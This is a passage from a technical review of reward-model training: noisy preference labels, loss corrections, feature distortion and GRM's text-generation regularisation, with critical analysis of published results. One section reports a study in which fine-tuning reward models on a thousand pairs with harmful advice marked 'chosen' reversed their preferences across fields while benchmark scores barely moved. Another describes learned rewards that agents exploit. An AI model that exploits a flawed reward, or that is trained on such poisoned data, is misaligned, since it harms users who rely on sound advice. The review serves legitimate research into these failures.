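corrected loss = [−(1 − ε) log σ(d) + ε log σ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε)

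A correctly labelled pair contributes this loss, and a flipped pair contributes the same loss with d replaced by −d. Averaging the two with weights 1 − ε and ε cancels the log σ(−d) terms and leaves −log σ(d), the ordinary loss on the correct label. Wu cites a version for DPO by Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024).

The cancellation works only on average. The term ε log σ(−d) falls without limit as d grows, but the training set has just one label for most pairs. A network that can memorise its training data could therefore keep lowering the loss indefinitely by widening every gap, including those with wrong labels.

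A safer correction builds the flips into the predicted probability:

noise-model loss = −log [ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(d)]

The expression in brackets is the chance of seeing the recorded label after random flips, so the loss never drops below −log(1 − ε). The table compares how strongly each loss widens the gap in favour of the marked answer, for three values of the probability the model already assigns to that answer. Both a and ε are 0.2, and a negative number means the loss narrows the gap.

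| Loss | Probability 0.05 | Probability 0.50 | Probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Label smoothing | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Flip-corrected | 1.28 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Noise-model | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

When the model strongly contradicts a label, the noise-model loss has a very small gradient, because a flipped label is the more likely explanation, while the flip-corrected loss has an even larger gradient than the ordinary loss. Both corrections assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. If annotators mostly make mistakes on pairs where the worse answer is longer, neither correction will remove the resulting preference for length.

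### Leaving out suspect labels

Pan and colleagues wanted a method for errors that depend on the answer. Theirs, called SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. It scores single answers with labels of 0 or 1, where 1 means good. A frozen language model first turns each answer into a vector z. The cost of matching the label of answer i with the model's prediction for answer j is

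cost = ‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(label of i, prediction for j)

where ℓ is a classification loss. A match is cheap if the two answers are similar and the prediction agrees with the label. At each training step, the method finds the cheapest way to match a fixed share of the labels, and leaves the rest out of the update. If one answer is marked bad but the model gives high scores to everything like it, that label is expensive to match and will probably be left out. Pan and colleagues set the share to one minus Cleanlab's estimate of the error rate.

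With 20% of training labels flipped at random and the test labels unchanged, SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error of the predictions from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best of fifteen earlier methods reached 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. A noise-model loss like the one above lowered the errors only to 0.080, 0.117 and 0.083. Most of SelectiveRM's gain came from leaving out some labels. A version that did so without considering the similarity of answers had errors of 0.065, 0.109 and 0.062.

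These experiments are quite different from ordinary reward-model training. Pan and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on the frozen vectors for up to 600 passes, with early stopping. This gave the network many more chances to memorise wrong labels than the usual single pass would. They also trained it on ratings they had reduced to two classes, rather than on preference pairs.

SelectiveRM depends on similar answers deserving similar scores. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may differ by one digit and have almost the same vectors, even though only one is correct. The method could then discard a correct label. It also cannot detect an error that annotators make on all similar answers, because the wrong label is then the consensus. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that noise that resembles a genuine pattern could cause their method to fail.

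### Why accuracy can look robust

Accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher, so it can stay high while randomly flipped labels make the margin between the scores shrink sharply. This shrinkage is also the easiest part of the damage to repair. It doesn't affect best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. In reinforcement learning, halving every score has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a developer can reverse it by halving β.

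Changes in which response the model ranks higher are more serious, and accuracy understates them because new correct rankings offset new errors. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of Wu's test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. About 6.1% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. With 30% swapped, the model ranked 20.4% of pairs differently. Some of these changes may be unrelated to the noise, since models trained on the same labels with different random seeds also disagree on close pairs.

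Wrong labels in the test set make a drop in accuracy look smaller than it is. If a share η of test labels are wrong at random and the model's true accuracy is A, its measured accuracy is η + (1 − 2η)A. If the low agreement on HH-RLHF came entirely from labelling errors and not from real differences in preference, η would be 24%, and measured accuracy would change only about half as much as true accuracy. DeBERTa's measured drop of 4.5 points would then correspond to a real drop of almost 9.

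A noisy test set can make a worse model look better. Wang and colleagues found that reward models trained without correction for noise did better on the original validation labels than models trained with corrected or smoothed labels. On GPT-4's labels, the uncorrected models' accuracy fluctuated considerably during training, while the corrected models' accuracy was stable. Wang and colleagues conclude that the uncorrected models had learned to reproduce the annotators' errors.

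Test pairs from the same source as the training data also miss errors that appear only in unfamiliar situations. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They learned rewards from 52,326 comparisons of robot behaviour, labelled using a known true reward. In a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, the learned reward ranked 96.6% of test pairs correctly, but a robot trained on it succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for one trained on the true reward. It had learned to fold its arm and spin, which the learned reward scored above successful reaching.

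In another task, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the learned reward used the signed distance between spoon and mouth. As a result, the reward kept rising as the spoon moved behind the patient's head. Tien and colleagues report that irrelevant input features and noisy preferences can each make such failures worse. In the reaching task, performance fell almost steadily as they added irrelevant features, although accuracy on test pairs changed only slightly.

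Statistical tests can detect label noise that doesn't show up in accuracy. Wu tested whether individual DeBERTa models trained on corrupted labels got different pairs right than models trained on the original labels. The test detected 10% corruption in 64% of comparisons and 20% corruption in all of them. But it requires a model trained on clean labels, which developers with noisy data do not have. A small margin does not prove damage either, since it may only reflect honest disagreement.

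The more direct check is to optimise against the reward model and evaluate the resulting answers. Wu did this with best-of-n sampling, and Yang and colleagues did it after flipping 25% of labels. Optimisation selects the highest-scoring answers, and a small error in ranking them can change which one is chosen. Ordinary test pairs include few comparisons between such answers.

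## Looking inside reward models for damaged features

Feature distortion refers to damage in a model's hidden states, but most experiments on reward models measure only accuracy. Low accuracy on unfamiliar data could come from damaged features, spurious cues, or a change in what annotators were asked to judge. More direct evidence comes from comparisons with models whose backbones are frozen during training, and from measurements of the hidden states themselves.

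### Frozen and trained backbones

Yang and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model with one whose backbone they froze. They trained both on Unified-Feedback and tested them on two out-of-distribution datasets, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench is a collection of human judgements of chatbot answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

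| Training pairs | Backbone | In-distribution | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Trained | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Trained | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Trained | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |

The frozen model won only one of the nine comparisons, on HHH-Alignment with 8,000 pairs. Yang and colleagues take this result as evidence of distortion and argue that with enough data the benefit of training the backbone outweighs the harm.

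The 3.7-point gap is weak evidence for this claim, because HHH-Alignment has only 221 comparisons and the gap amounts to about eight of them. If the two models disagreed on a fifth of the test, or 44 comparisons, the frozen model would have been right on about 26 of these and the trained model on 18. Two equally good models would split 44 disagreements at least that unevenly about 29% of the time. The frozen model's score on this test also fell by 2.4 points between 8,000 and 400,000 training pairs, even though its features could not change.

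If the gap is real, it probably does not come from memorising a small sample, because the trained model was 3.9 points better on new pairs from the training source. Feature distortion could explain this pattern, but so could a spurious cue in Unified-Feedback. The frozen model also had a nonlinear head, while the trained one had a linear head. At most, the comparison shows that training the backbone made the model transfer worse to one test. Yang and colleagues did not measure whether the features had changed.

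### Measuring the hidden states

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, measured hidden states, but to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on harmful material in one narrow field makes it behave badly in others. They started with two strong public reward models, based on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, whose developers had already trained them on 26 million preference pairs.

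Puri and Prakash trained copies of each model on another 1,000 pairs of answers to requests for either medical or financial advice, with the harmful answer marked "chosen". As a control, they trained another copy on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was marked "chosen". Most runs used LoRA for one pass over the data, with a trainable reward head. The test set had 799 pairs from eight fields of advice, each with one sound and one harmful answer. A different language model wrote these pairs, so that the reward models could not succeed by recognising the style of the training data.

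For each test pair, they measured the angle between the two answers' hidden states in the final layer. An angle near zero means the two vectors point in almost the same direction. The table gives the typical angle in degrees for the hidden state at the final token, which the reward head reads, and for the hidden states averaged over the whole answer.

| Model and position | Original | Politeness control | Harmful medical | Harmful financial |
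|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, final token | 27.6 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama, whole answer | 28.9 | 23.9 | 22.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen, final token | 31.3 | 8.0 | 11.8 | 11.7 |
| Qwen, whole answer | 17.9 | 13.2 | 11.2 | 13.1 |

The angle at the final token collapsed in every case, including the harmless control. The whole-answer angle fell much less, so the backbone still distinguished sound from harmful advice at other positions. Full fine-tuning of the Llama model produced a similar collapse, so LoRA was not the cause.

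The original models preferred the sound answer in all 799 pairs. The Llama model preferred the harmful answer in 86.0% of the pairs from the seven other fields after training on harmful medical advice, and in 97.3% after training on harmful financial advice. The politeness control preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of all pairs, or 19.4% with full fine-tuning.

The reversal would hardly have shown up on a standard benchmark. On *RewardBench 2* (2025), the Llama model's overall score fell from 83.8% to 79.0% after the financial training and 78.5% after the medical training. Both retrained models still outscored the original Qwen reward model. Scores on the safety questions fell further, from 96.3% to 89.8% and 85.3% respectively, but the models did not reverse their preferences there either.

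### Compression and rotation

Ignoring the added constant b, a score is the length of the hidden state times the length of the head's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. In the original Llama model, the average hidden state was at 77.9° to the weight vector for sound answers and 92.8° for harmful ones. The hidden states have a length of about 145 and the weight vector about 1, so these angles correspond to average scores of about 30 and −7.

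Training changed these angles in two ways, which Puri and Prakash call compression and rotation. Compression brought the two kinds of answer closer together. In the politeness control, the difference between their angles to the head shrank from 14.9° to 1.2°, and the average score gap shrank from 37 to 3, though sound answers still scored higher. Rotation determined which kind of answer scored higher. In the Llama models trained on harmful advice, the hidden states of harmful answers ended up 1.0° to 1.4° closer to the head than those of sound answers. The head itself turned by less than half a degree.

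Compression came before the reversal. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the difference in angle had shrunk by 70% in the Llama models trained on harmful advice, but they still preferred the sound answer in over 90% of pairs. Once the two kinds of answer are this close together, a small rotation is enough to reverse their order. Puri and Prakash note that they have not shown compression to be necessary for the reversal, and suggest testing this with a penalty that preserves the original score gaps.

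Puri and Prakash also used the same 1,000 pairs to train the ordinary language models that the reward models came from, with either the DPO loss or the SFT loss on the harmful answers. These models have no reward head, so they counted how often the harmful answer had the higher average log-probability per token. The table gives ranges across the medical and financial data.

| Model | Harmful answer preferred | Angle at the final token |
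|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 24.8% | 19.0° |
| Llama, SFT | 54.2–56.1% | 8–9° |
| Llama, DPO | 66.8–71.2% | 51.0–56.4° |
| Qwen, original | 22.5% | 18.9° |
| Qwen, SFT | 46.3–47.4% | 16.8–18.3° |
| Qwen, DPO | 30.0–30.9% | 25.5–26.8° |

DPO widened the angle in both models, although its loss has the same form as the reward models' loss. One difference is that a reward model's loss depends on one hidden state per answer, while DPO adds up log-probabilities over every token. The starting points also differed, because the reward models had already learned strong preferences for sound advice.

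GRM uses the SFT loss to protect hidden states, but on its own that loss cut the angle in Llama by more than half. Training a model to generate text therefore does not by itself keep its hidden states from changing. The effect could be different in GRM, where the SFT loss has a small weight and trains on ordinary chosen answers.

### How this differs from feature distortion

In the theory, distortion starts with a random head. The reward models that Puri and Prakash used had well-trained heads that barely moved, so a random head cannot have caused the compression. But a good starting head protects the features only if it already fits the new labels, and these heads did not. Training on harmful advice reversed preferences that the models held strongly, so the errors were very large, and the gradient on the features is proportional to the error.

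The pattern of changes also differed from distortion, which does not alter features in directions that the training data do not cover. Here, the score gaps collapsed in every field of advice. In the control, which was trained only on medical questions, the average gap shrank from 35.9 to 2.0 on medical pairs and from 43.6 to 4.3 on pairs about relationships. The medical gap shrank by a larger proportion, as the theory predicts, but this difference is small compared with the drop in both gaps.

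In the linear model, training moves hidden states only along the direction of the head, because the head's weights multiply every term in the gradient. In the Llama control, however, the distance between the two answers' hidden states at right angles to the head fell from about 58 to about 9, as estimated from the reported angles and scores. The head's score does not depend on these directions, so the linear model does not explain this loss of separation.

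A centring term in the training loss may explain much of the compression. Puri and Prakash gave this term a coefficient of 0.01. In its usual form, it adds 0.01 times the squared sum of a pair's two scores to the loss, which pulls scores towards zero. Sound answers scored about 30 in the original Llama model. If the answers in the control's training pairs scored about the same, the term would have started at 0.01 × 60² = 36 per pair, while the Bradley–Terry loss for two equal scores is only 0.69. Training could remove this penalty by turning every hidden state until it was at right angles to the head. Something close to this happened, as the average score of sound answers fell to about 0.1 and the hidden states of answers to different questions became almost parallel. Repeating the control without the centring term would show how much of the compression comes from learning preferences.

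It is also unclear how much of the compression counts as damage, because shrinking all the scores does not change any rankings. The control's 9.5% error rate reflects changed rankings, but spurious cues may account for it. The polite answers in its training data were 29% longer than the others and had 37% more hedging words, such as "might" or "usually". After training, the correlation between the control's scores on the test pairs and hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26, and the harmful test answers hedged more than the sound ones. On a separate set of open-ended questions, the control preferred the harmful answer in only 0.1% of pairs.

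The experiment shows that a small amount of narrow training can greatly change the hidden states that a reward head takes as input, while benchmark accuracy changes only slightly. It does not show that this happens when a reward model is first trained on a broad dataset. Nearly every condition was run only once.

### Learning preferences without changing the backbone

If pretrained features are worth protecting, a small head should be able to find preferences in them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to recognisable ideas. SparseRM works in three steps:

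1. It counts how often each direction is active in chosen and in rejected answers, and keeps the 128 directions most typical of each.
2. It measures how far an answer's hidden state extends along each of these 256 directions.
3. A small network turns the 256 numbers into a score.

With Gemma-2-9B as the frozen backbone and about 1,000 labelled pairs per task, SparseRM reached 94.4% accuracy on safety, 90.2% on attempts to provoke harmful answers and 93.6% on truthfulness. It beat all four reward models with LoRA-trained backbones on truthfulness and most of them on the other two tasks. A head on the raw hidden states, which Liu and colleagues call DenseRM, scored 94.7%, 90.3% and 93.6%, so the dictionary was not essential for accuracy.

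These figures are far above the 62–64% that Yang and colleagues' frozen model reached on Unified-Feedback. Telling safe from unsafe answers is probably easier than ranking answers of every kind, and the choice of layer may also matter. SparseRM uses layer 31 of 42, while Yang and colleagues used the final layer, from which the model predicts the next token. Li and colleagues found, with frozen models of images and text, that the depth of the layer affects which signals a reward head detects.

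SparseRM and DenseRM differed more when the developers used them to filter training data for DPO. The policy generated new pairs of answers, and the developers discarded pairs in which the reward model gave the supposedly better answer a lower score. After training on the remaining pairs, the policy scored 79.9% on safety with SparseRM and 78.7% with DenseRM, compared with 78.1% without a filter. The gap between SparseRM and DenseRM was 0.9 points on provoked harmful answers and 0.3 on truthfulness. Liu and colleagues suggest that raw hidden states are more sensitive to the change from the training data to the policy's own answers.

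Both methods leave the backbone frozen, so feature distortion can't explain the difference between them. The difference is small for tests of about 1,000 pairs, but if it is real, it must come from how the head learned to use the backbone's features. A reward model can therefore transfer badly even when its pretrained features are intact.

Freezing parameters can reduce accuracy when a reward model has more to learn. *DiT-Reward* (2026) builds image reward models on an image generator. Training the whole backbone instead of only the head raised accuracy by 5.3 to 9.5 points on four benchmarks, with the same data and loss. *GRAM* (2025) reports that freezing some parameters raised the RewardBench accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter reward model by 2.6 points, with no similar gain for a 3-billion-parameter model. Freezing also lowered accuracy on in-distribution tests. Because freezing limits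 both overfitting and feature distortion, a reduction in either could explain the larger model's gain.

### What the backbone contributes

The distortion theorem requires good pretrained features, and backbones differ greatly in how well they support reward modelling. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models built on 40 chat models with up to 10.3 billion parameters, all trained on the same small preference dataset with the learning rate tuned for each model. On RewardBench, the best backbones did up to 14% better than Llama models of similar size, which are the most common choice. Reward-model accuracy also correlated at 0.8 or more with scores on several ordinary language benchmarks, which suggests that reward models rely heavily on abilities acquired before preference training.

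Models gain some of these abilities after pretraining. Ahrabian and colleagues compared reward models built on successive versions of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model. The reward model built on the pretrained Llama model that Tulu 3 started from scored 72.9%. The score rose to 84.2% with the supervised fine-tuned version, then fell to 81.6% after DPO and 80.2% after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Of the four RewardBench categories, reasoning fell the most after supervised fine-tuning, from 85.8% to 78.5%.

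The fall after supervised fine-tuning shows that further training can make a backbone less suitable for reward modelling even when it keeps its language head, so a new head is not the only possible source of harm. But these are comparisons of starting points, so they don't show what happens to the features during reward-model training.

Some evidence suggests that a backbone's influence survives that training. *RewardBench 2* finds that reward models rank answers written by their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models do, even when the comparison separates models by their preference data. Preserving features may therefore preserve a bias along with useful knowledge.

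### The missing experiment

To test the explanation behind GRM, researchers would need to train reward models from the same language model with and without a text-generation loss, and measure how the hidden states change. No published study appears to have done this. The closest is *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which used a direct penalty on changes in the hidden states. The penalty is the average squared distance, over the tokens of both answers, between the reward model's final-layer hidden states and those of a frozen copy of the original model.

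Le and colleagues trained a Llama reward model with 8 billion parameters on labels from a weaker model, which makes the study relevant to noisy data as well. The weaker model, with 1 billion parameters, learned from correct labels and then labelled new pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The penalty raised the larger model's in-distribution accuracy from 75.7% to 77.6%. Accuracy also rose from 68.7% to 71.8% on UltraFeedback and from 54.4% to 61.2% on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

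Le and colleagues then compared the reward models' hidden states with the original model's, using two standard measures of similarity. Without the penalty, the middle and final layers changed most, and the penalty generally reduced the change. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) also found large changes in the late layers of language models fine-tuned on other tasks.

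To test whether the preserved features were useful, Le and colleagues froze the trained reward models and fitted a new linear head to each, using correct labels from HelpSteer3. The head on the penalised model was more accurate by 4.1 points on HelpSteer3, 4.9 on Anthropic's data and 0.9 on UltraFeedback. This is better evidence than the distance the hidden states moved, because they can move a long way without losing information. But the comparison left out the original language model, so we can't tell whether ordinary training destroyed useful information or the penalty helped the model add some.

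Stopping early, using a smaller LoRA correction and penalising changes to the weights all helped on Anthropic's data, but each gave less than half the gain of penalising changes to the hidden states. Making the hidden-state penalty 100 times stronger kept the hidden states closer to the original but lowered accuracy. In one case, a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3, the penalty lowered accuracy on Anthropic's data from 59.4% to 56.8%. Le and colleagues do not claim that changes in the hidden states are the only cause of poor transfer, because their datasets also differ in prompts, writing style and annotation rules.

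GRM's loss constrains the hidden states less directly than this penalty, so these results may not apply to GRM. A full test would start from an ordinary language model with a randomly initialised head and compare at least four versions: no added loss, GRM's SFT loss, a distance penalty, and a head trained on frozen features before backbone training begins. Each version would need several runs on both small and large datasets, with correct labels and with deliberately flipped ones.

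The key test would be to fit a fresh head with correct labels on the original backbone and on each trained one, then compare their accuracy. If distortion is the problem, ordinary training should lower the fresh head's accuracy on unfamiliar data, and GRM's loss should restore it. If the fresh heads do equally well on all the backbones but GRM's own scores are still better, the benefit must come from how its reward head uses the features.

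## Accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons

Without measurements of GRM's hidden states, the evidence for text-generation regularisation comes mostly from accuracy tests. Yang and colleagues ran these tests on small models in 2024, and later methods have scored higher. The team's ablations, which remove or replace one part of the method at a time, are still the most direct evidence on why the extra loss helps.

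### The 2024 tests

Yang and colleagues trained each reward model on 400,000 or 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. For the in-distribution test, they held out 8,000 pairs from the same collection. The out-of-distribution tests were

- HHH-Alignment, scored as the average over its four subsets;
- MT-Bench, with human votes on chatbots' answers to 80 questions;
- RewardBench, scored as the average over chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

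The backbones were instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B.

The experiments included an ordinary reward model and three alternatives. The margin baseline uses the loss −log σ(r_c − r_r − m), where r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers and m comes from the quality ratings in Unified-Feedback. A chosen answer with a much better rating therefore has to outscore the rejected one by more. Label smoothing treats each label as possibly wrong. The ensemble averages the scores of three reward models trained from different random seeds, which takes about three times the computation.

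The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first three tests use Gemma 2B, and both GRM rows use the SFT loss. The version with a linear head has published scores only on RewardBench.

| Pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench, 2B | RewardBench, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.2 | 76.3 |
| 400,000 | Margin | 72.0 | 75.0 | 72.6 | 70.2 | 74.5 |
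| 400,000 | Label smoothing | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 70.6 | 76.3 |
| 400,000 | Ensemble | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 71.0 | 76.6 |
| 400,000 | GRM, two-layer head | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 70.8 | 77.6 |
| 400,000 | GRM, linear head | – | – | – | 71.5 | 79.5 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Margin | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 66.1 | 62.8 |
| 40,000 | Label smoothing | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 | 61.1 | 72.1 |
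| 40,000 | Ensemble | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 65.2 | 69.3 |
| 40,000 | GRM, two-layer head | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 | 78.4 |
| 40,000 | GRM, linear head | – | – | – | 69.5 | 78.3 |

Of the first three tests, GRM gained most on HHH-Alignment, by 6.4 points with 400,000 pairs and 8.4 with 40,000. With Mistral 7B, cutting the data to a tenth lowered the RewardBench average by 8.1 points for the ordinary model but only 1.2 for GRM with a linear head.

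The averages hide large changes in individual RewardBench categories. With Gemma 2B, GRM with a linear head lost only 2 points on average when trained on less data, but its safety accuracy fell from 80.3% to 65.4%. The ordinary model's safety accuracy fell slightly less, from 73.8% to 59.9%. GRM's average held up because its reasoning accuracy rose from 69.3% to 77.0%. Less data should not improve reasoning, so some of this rise is probably luck. GRM's robustness looks more genuine with Mistral 7B, where GRM lost 4.8 points on safety and the ordinary model lost 12.0.

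Other methods scored higher than GRM on some tests. The ensemble was slightly ahead on MT-Bench with 400,000 pairs. On the reasoning questions with Gemma 2B and the larger dataset, label smoothing scored 77.4% and GRM with a linear head scored 69.3%. With 40,000 pairs, GRM with its default two-layer head was less accurate than the ordinary model on chat (94.1% against 95.8%) and on reasoning (61.5% against 64.8%).

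Yang and colleagues also trained all the weights of Llama 3 8B on one of the largest open preference datasets, with about 700,000 pairs. The resulting GRM scored 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for FsfairX, an existing reward model with the same backbone and training data. Most of the difference came from reasoning, where GRM scored 92.3% and FsfairX scored 86.4%. But another team trained FsfairX, so the two models may differ in more than GRM's text-generation loss.

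### Test size and variation between runs

If a model's accuracy is p on n independent comparisons, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table compares this error with GRM's gains over the ordinary model, in percentage points. The RewardBench gains are for the linear head.

| Test | Comparisons | Standard error | Gain, 400,000 pairs | Gain, 40,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback | 8,000 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
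| HHH-Alignment | 221 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 8.4 |
| MT-Bench | About 3,300, with ties | At least 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| RewardBench, 2B | 2,985 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| RewardBench, 7B | 2,985 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 10.1 |

The standard error of the difference between two models scored on the same comparisons depends on how often they disagree, which Yang and colleagues don't report. If GRM and the ordinary model disagreed on a fifth of HHH-Alignment, the standard error would be about 3 points, and the two gains would be roughly 2.1 and 2.8 standard errors. The 6.4-point gain amounts to about 14 comparisons.

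MT-Bench is larger, but all its votes are on the same 80 questions. If votes on the same question had a correlation of 0.05, the standard error would rise from 0.8 to about 1.4 points.

These figures account only for variation from the choice of test questions. A different random seed or sample of 40,000 pairs would also change the scores, but the published tables give one score per method, with no range across seeds.

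The label-smoothing baseline may accidentally show how large this variation is. With d for the score gap r_c − r_r and ε = 0.1, the printed formula is

loss = −[(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(d)] = −0.8 log σ(d)

Real label smoothing has σ(−d) in the second term. As printed, the formula only multiplies the ordinary loss by 0.8, and the optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels such a constant factor. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains the same formula.

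This may be a misprint. But if the training code matches what was printed, the label-smoothing rows are in effect a second run of the ordinary reward model. Rerunning Mistral 7B on 40,000 pairs would then have raised the RewardBench average from 68.2% to 72.1%, and accuracy on reasoning from 57.9% to 79.7%.

The different versions of GRM provide an informal substitute for repeated runs. With Mistral 7B and 40,000 pairs, four versions with different heads and text-generation losses all scored between 77.8% and 78.6% on RewardBench, while no other method scored above 72.1%. Zhang and colleagues list lower scores for GRM in this setting, 74.9% to 76.4%, which they credit to the GRM paper and which may come from an earlier version of it. These are still well above the other methods' scores, and GRM's lead in this setting is the most convincing of the RewardBench results.

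The results for Gemma 2B are much less clear. With 40,000 pairs, the same four versions had accuracies from 61.7% to 69.5%, and the least accurate version did worse than the ordinary model.

### Preserving features or adapting to the data

If GRM works by preserving pretrained features, almost any ordinary text should be good enough for its extra loss, but the choice of text should matter if GRM works by adapting the backbone to the kinds of prompts and answers it has to judge. Yang and colleagues tried several replacements for the SFT loss on Gemma 2B. Each cell gives accuracy with 400,000 pairs, then with 40,000.

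| Added loss | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 72.1 / 68.8 | 73.4 / 70.3 | 71.2 / 69.1 |
| SFT on chosen answers | 73.2 / 71.5 | 79.8 / 78.7 | 73.4 / 73.0 |
| Prediction of pretraining text | 73.0 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 74.5 | 74.3 / 72.9 |
| DPO | 73.8 / 70.2 | 79.2 / 71.6 | 73.4 / 71.3 |
| DPO without a reference | 73.9 / 71.4 | 79.7 / 76.6 | 73.0 / 72.1 |
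| Direct reward for chosen answers | 71.7 / 69.5 | 75.0 / 70.0 | 70.7 / 69.6 |

With 400,000 pairs, pretraining text worked as well as the chosen answers. This supports the view that chosen answers help by preserving the backbone, since pretraining text doesn't resemble the answers in the tests. With 40,000 pairs, pretraining text gave half of the gain from chosen answers on HHH-Alignment and nearly all of it on MT-Bench. The shortfall on HHH-Alignment is about nine comparisons, so it is weak evidence that chosen answers help by adapting the backbone. The 0.7-point difference on Unified-Feedback also supports adaptation, but it is small too.

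The preservation explanation fits the DPO results less well. The DPO loss does not guarantee fluent text, yet with 400,000 pairs it did as well as the SFT loss. All four losses that use the language head scored between 79.2% and 79.8% on HHH-Alignment, so something else they have in common may be responsible.

GRM's higher accuracy could come from its two-layer reward head, since the ordinary model has a linear one. Setting α to 0 removes the text-generation loss but should leave the head in place. Accuracy on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench was then lower than with the best values of α, so the head cannot explain the whole gain. GRM also does well on RewardBench with a linear head.

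The direct reward for chosen answers, which does not use the language head, made almost no difference with 40,000 pairs and had mixed effects with 400,000. So emphasising the chosen answers is not enough to produce the benefit, which seems to depend on predicting text. Preservation and adaptation both remain possible explanations, since both would work through text prediction.

When Yang and colleagues used the standard SFT loss with 40,000 pairs, raising its weight α from 0.001 to 0.005 lowered accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 80.7% to 72.4%, erasing nearly all of the method's benefit. Accuracy on Unified-Feedback also fell, from 70.8% to 69.7%. Too large a weight probably stops the backbone from learning the preferences. The published comparison of α values uses HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. If it also guided the choice of the default α, the main scores on those tests are slightly too high.

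In a further test with 8,000 pairs, GRM scored 69.0% on Unified-Feedback, 71.9% on HHH-Alignment and 69.8% on MT-Bench. Its in-distribution gain over the ordinary model fell from 2.9 points with 8,000 pairs to 2.7 with 40,000 and 1.1 with 400,000. This decline would be expected if the loss also reduces overfitting, which matters less as data grow. Less reliance on cues built into Unified-Feedback would not explain the gain, because it would not raise in-distribution accuracy.

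The gain on HHH-Alignment shows no such trend, at 6.8, 8.4 and 6.4 points. A benefit that persists with 400,000 training pairs is more likely to come from better features than from less memorisation. However, HHH-Alignment has only 221 comparisons, so it could easily fail to show a decline of a few points.

### A newer backbone and flipped labels

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same protocol to test a rival method. Its Gemma 2B scores for the ordinary model and for GRM with the SFT loss match those of Yang and colleagues exactly, so they are presumably copied. But the paper also tests a newer backbone, Gemma 2 2B, and repeats the comparison with 25% of the training labels flipped, so it comes closest to an independent test of GRM.

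The ordinary model was already much better on the newer backbone, scoring 86.4% on HHH-Alignment after training on 400,000 pairs, while GRM scored 88.2%. The table shows GRM's gain over the ordinary model on Gemma 2 2B, in percentage points.

| Pairs | Labels flipped | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | None | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 40,000 | 25% | 3.9 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 11.3 |
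| 400,000 | None | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| 400,000 | 25% | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.1 | −0.6 |

With correct labels, GRM's gain on HHH-Alignment is less than a third of its gain on the older Gemma. The feature-distortion theory would not obviously predict this, because if pretrained features are better, there is more to preserve. A stronger model may make fewer of these easy mistakes, leaving GRM fewer to correct.

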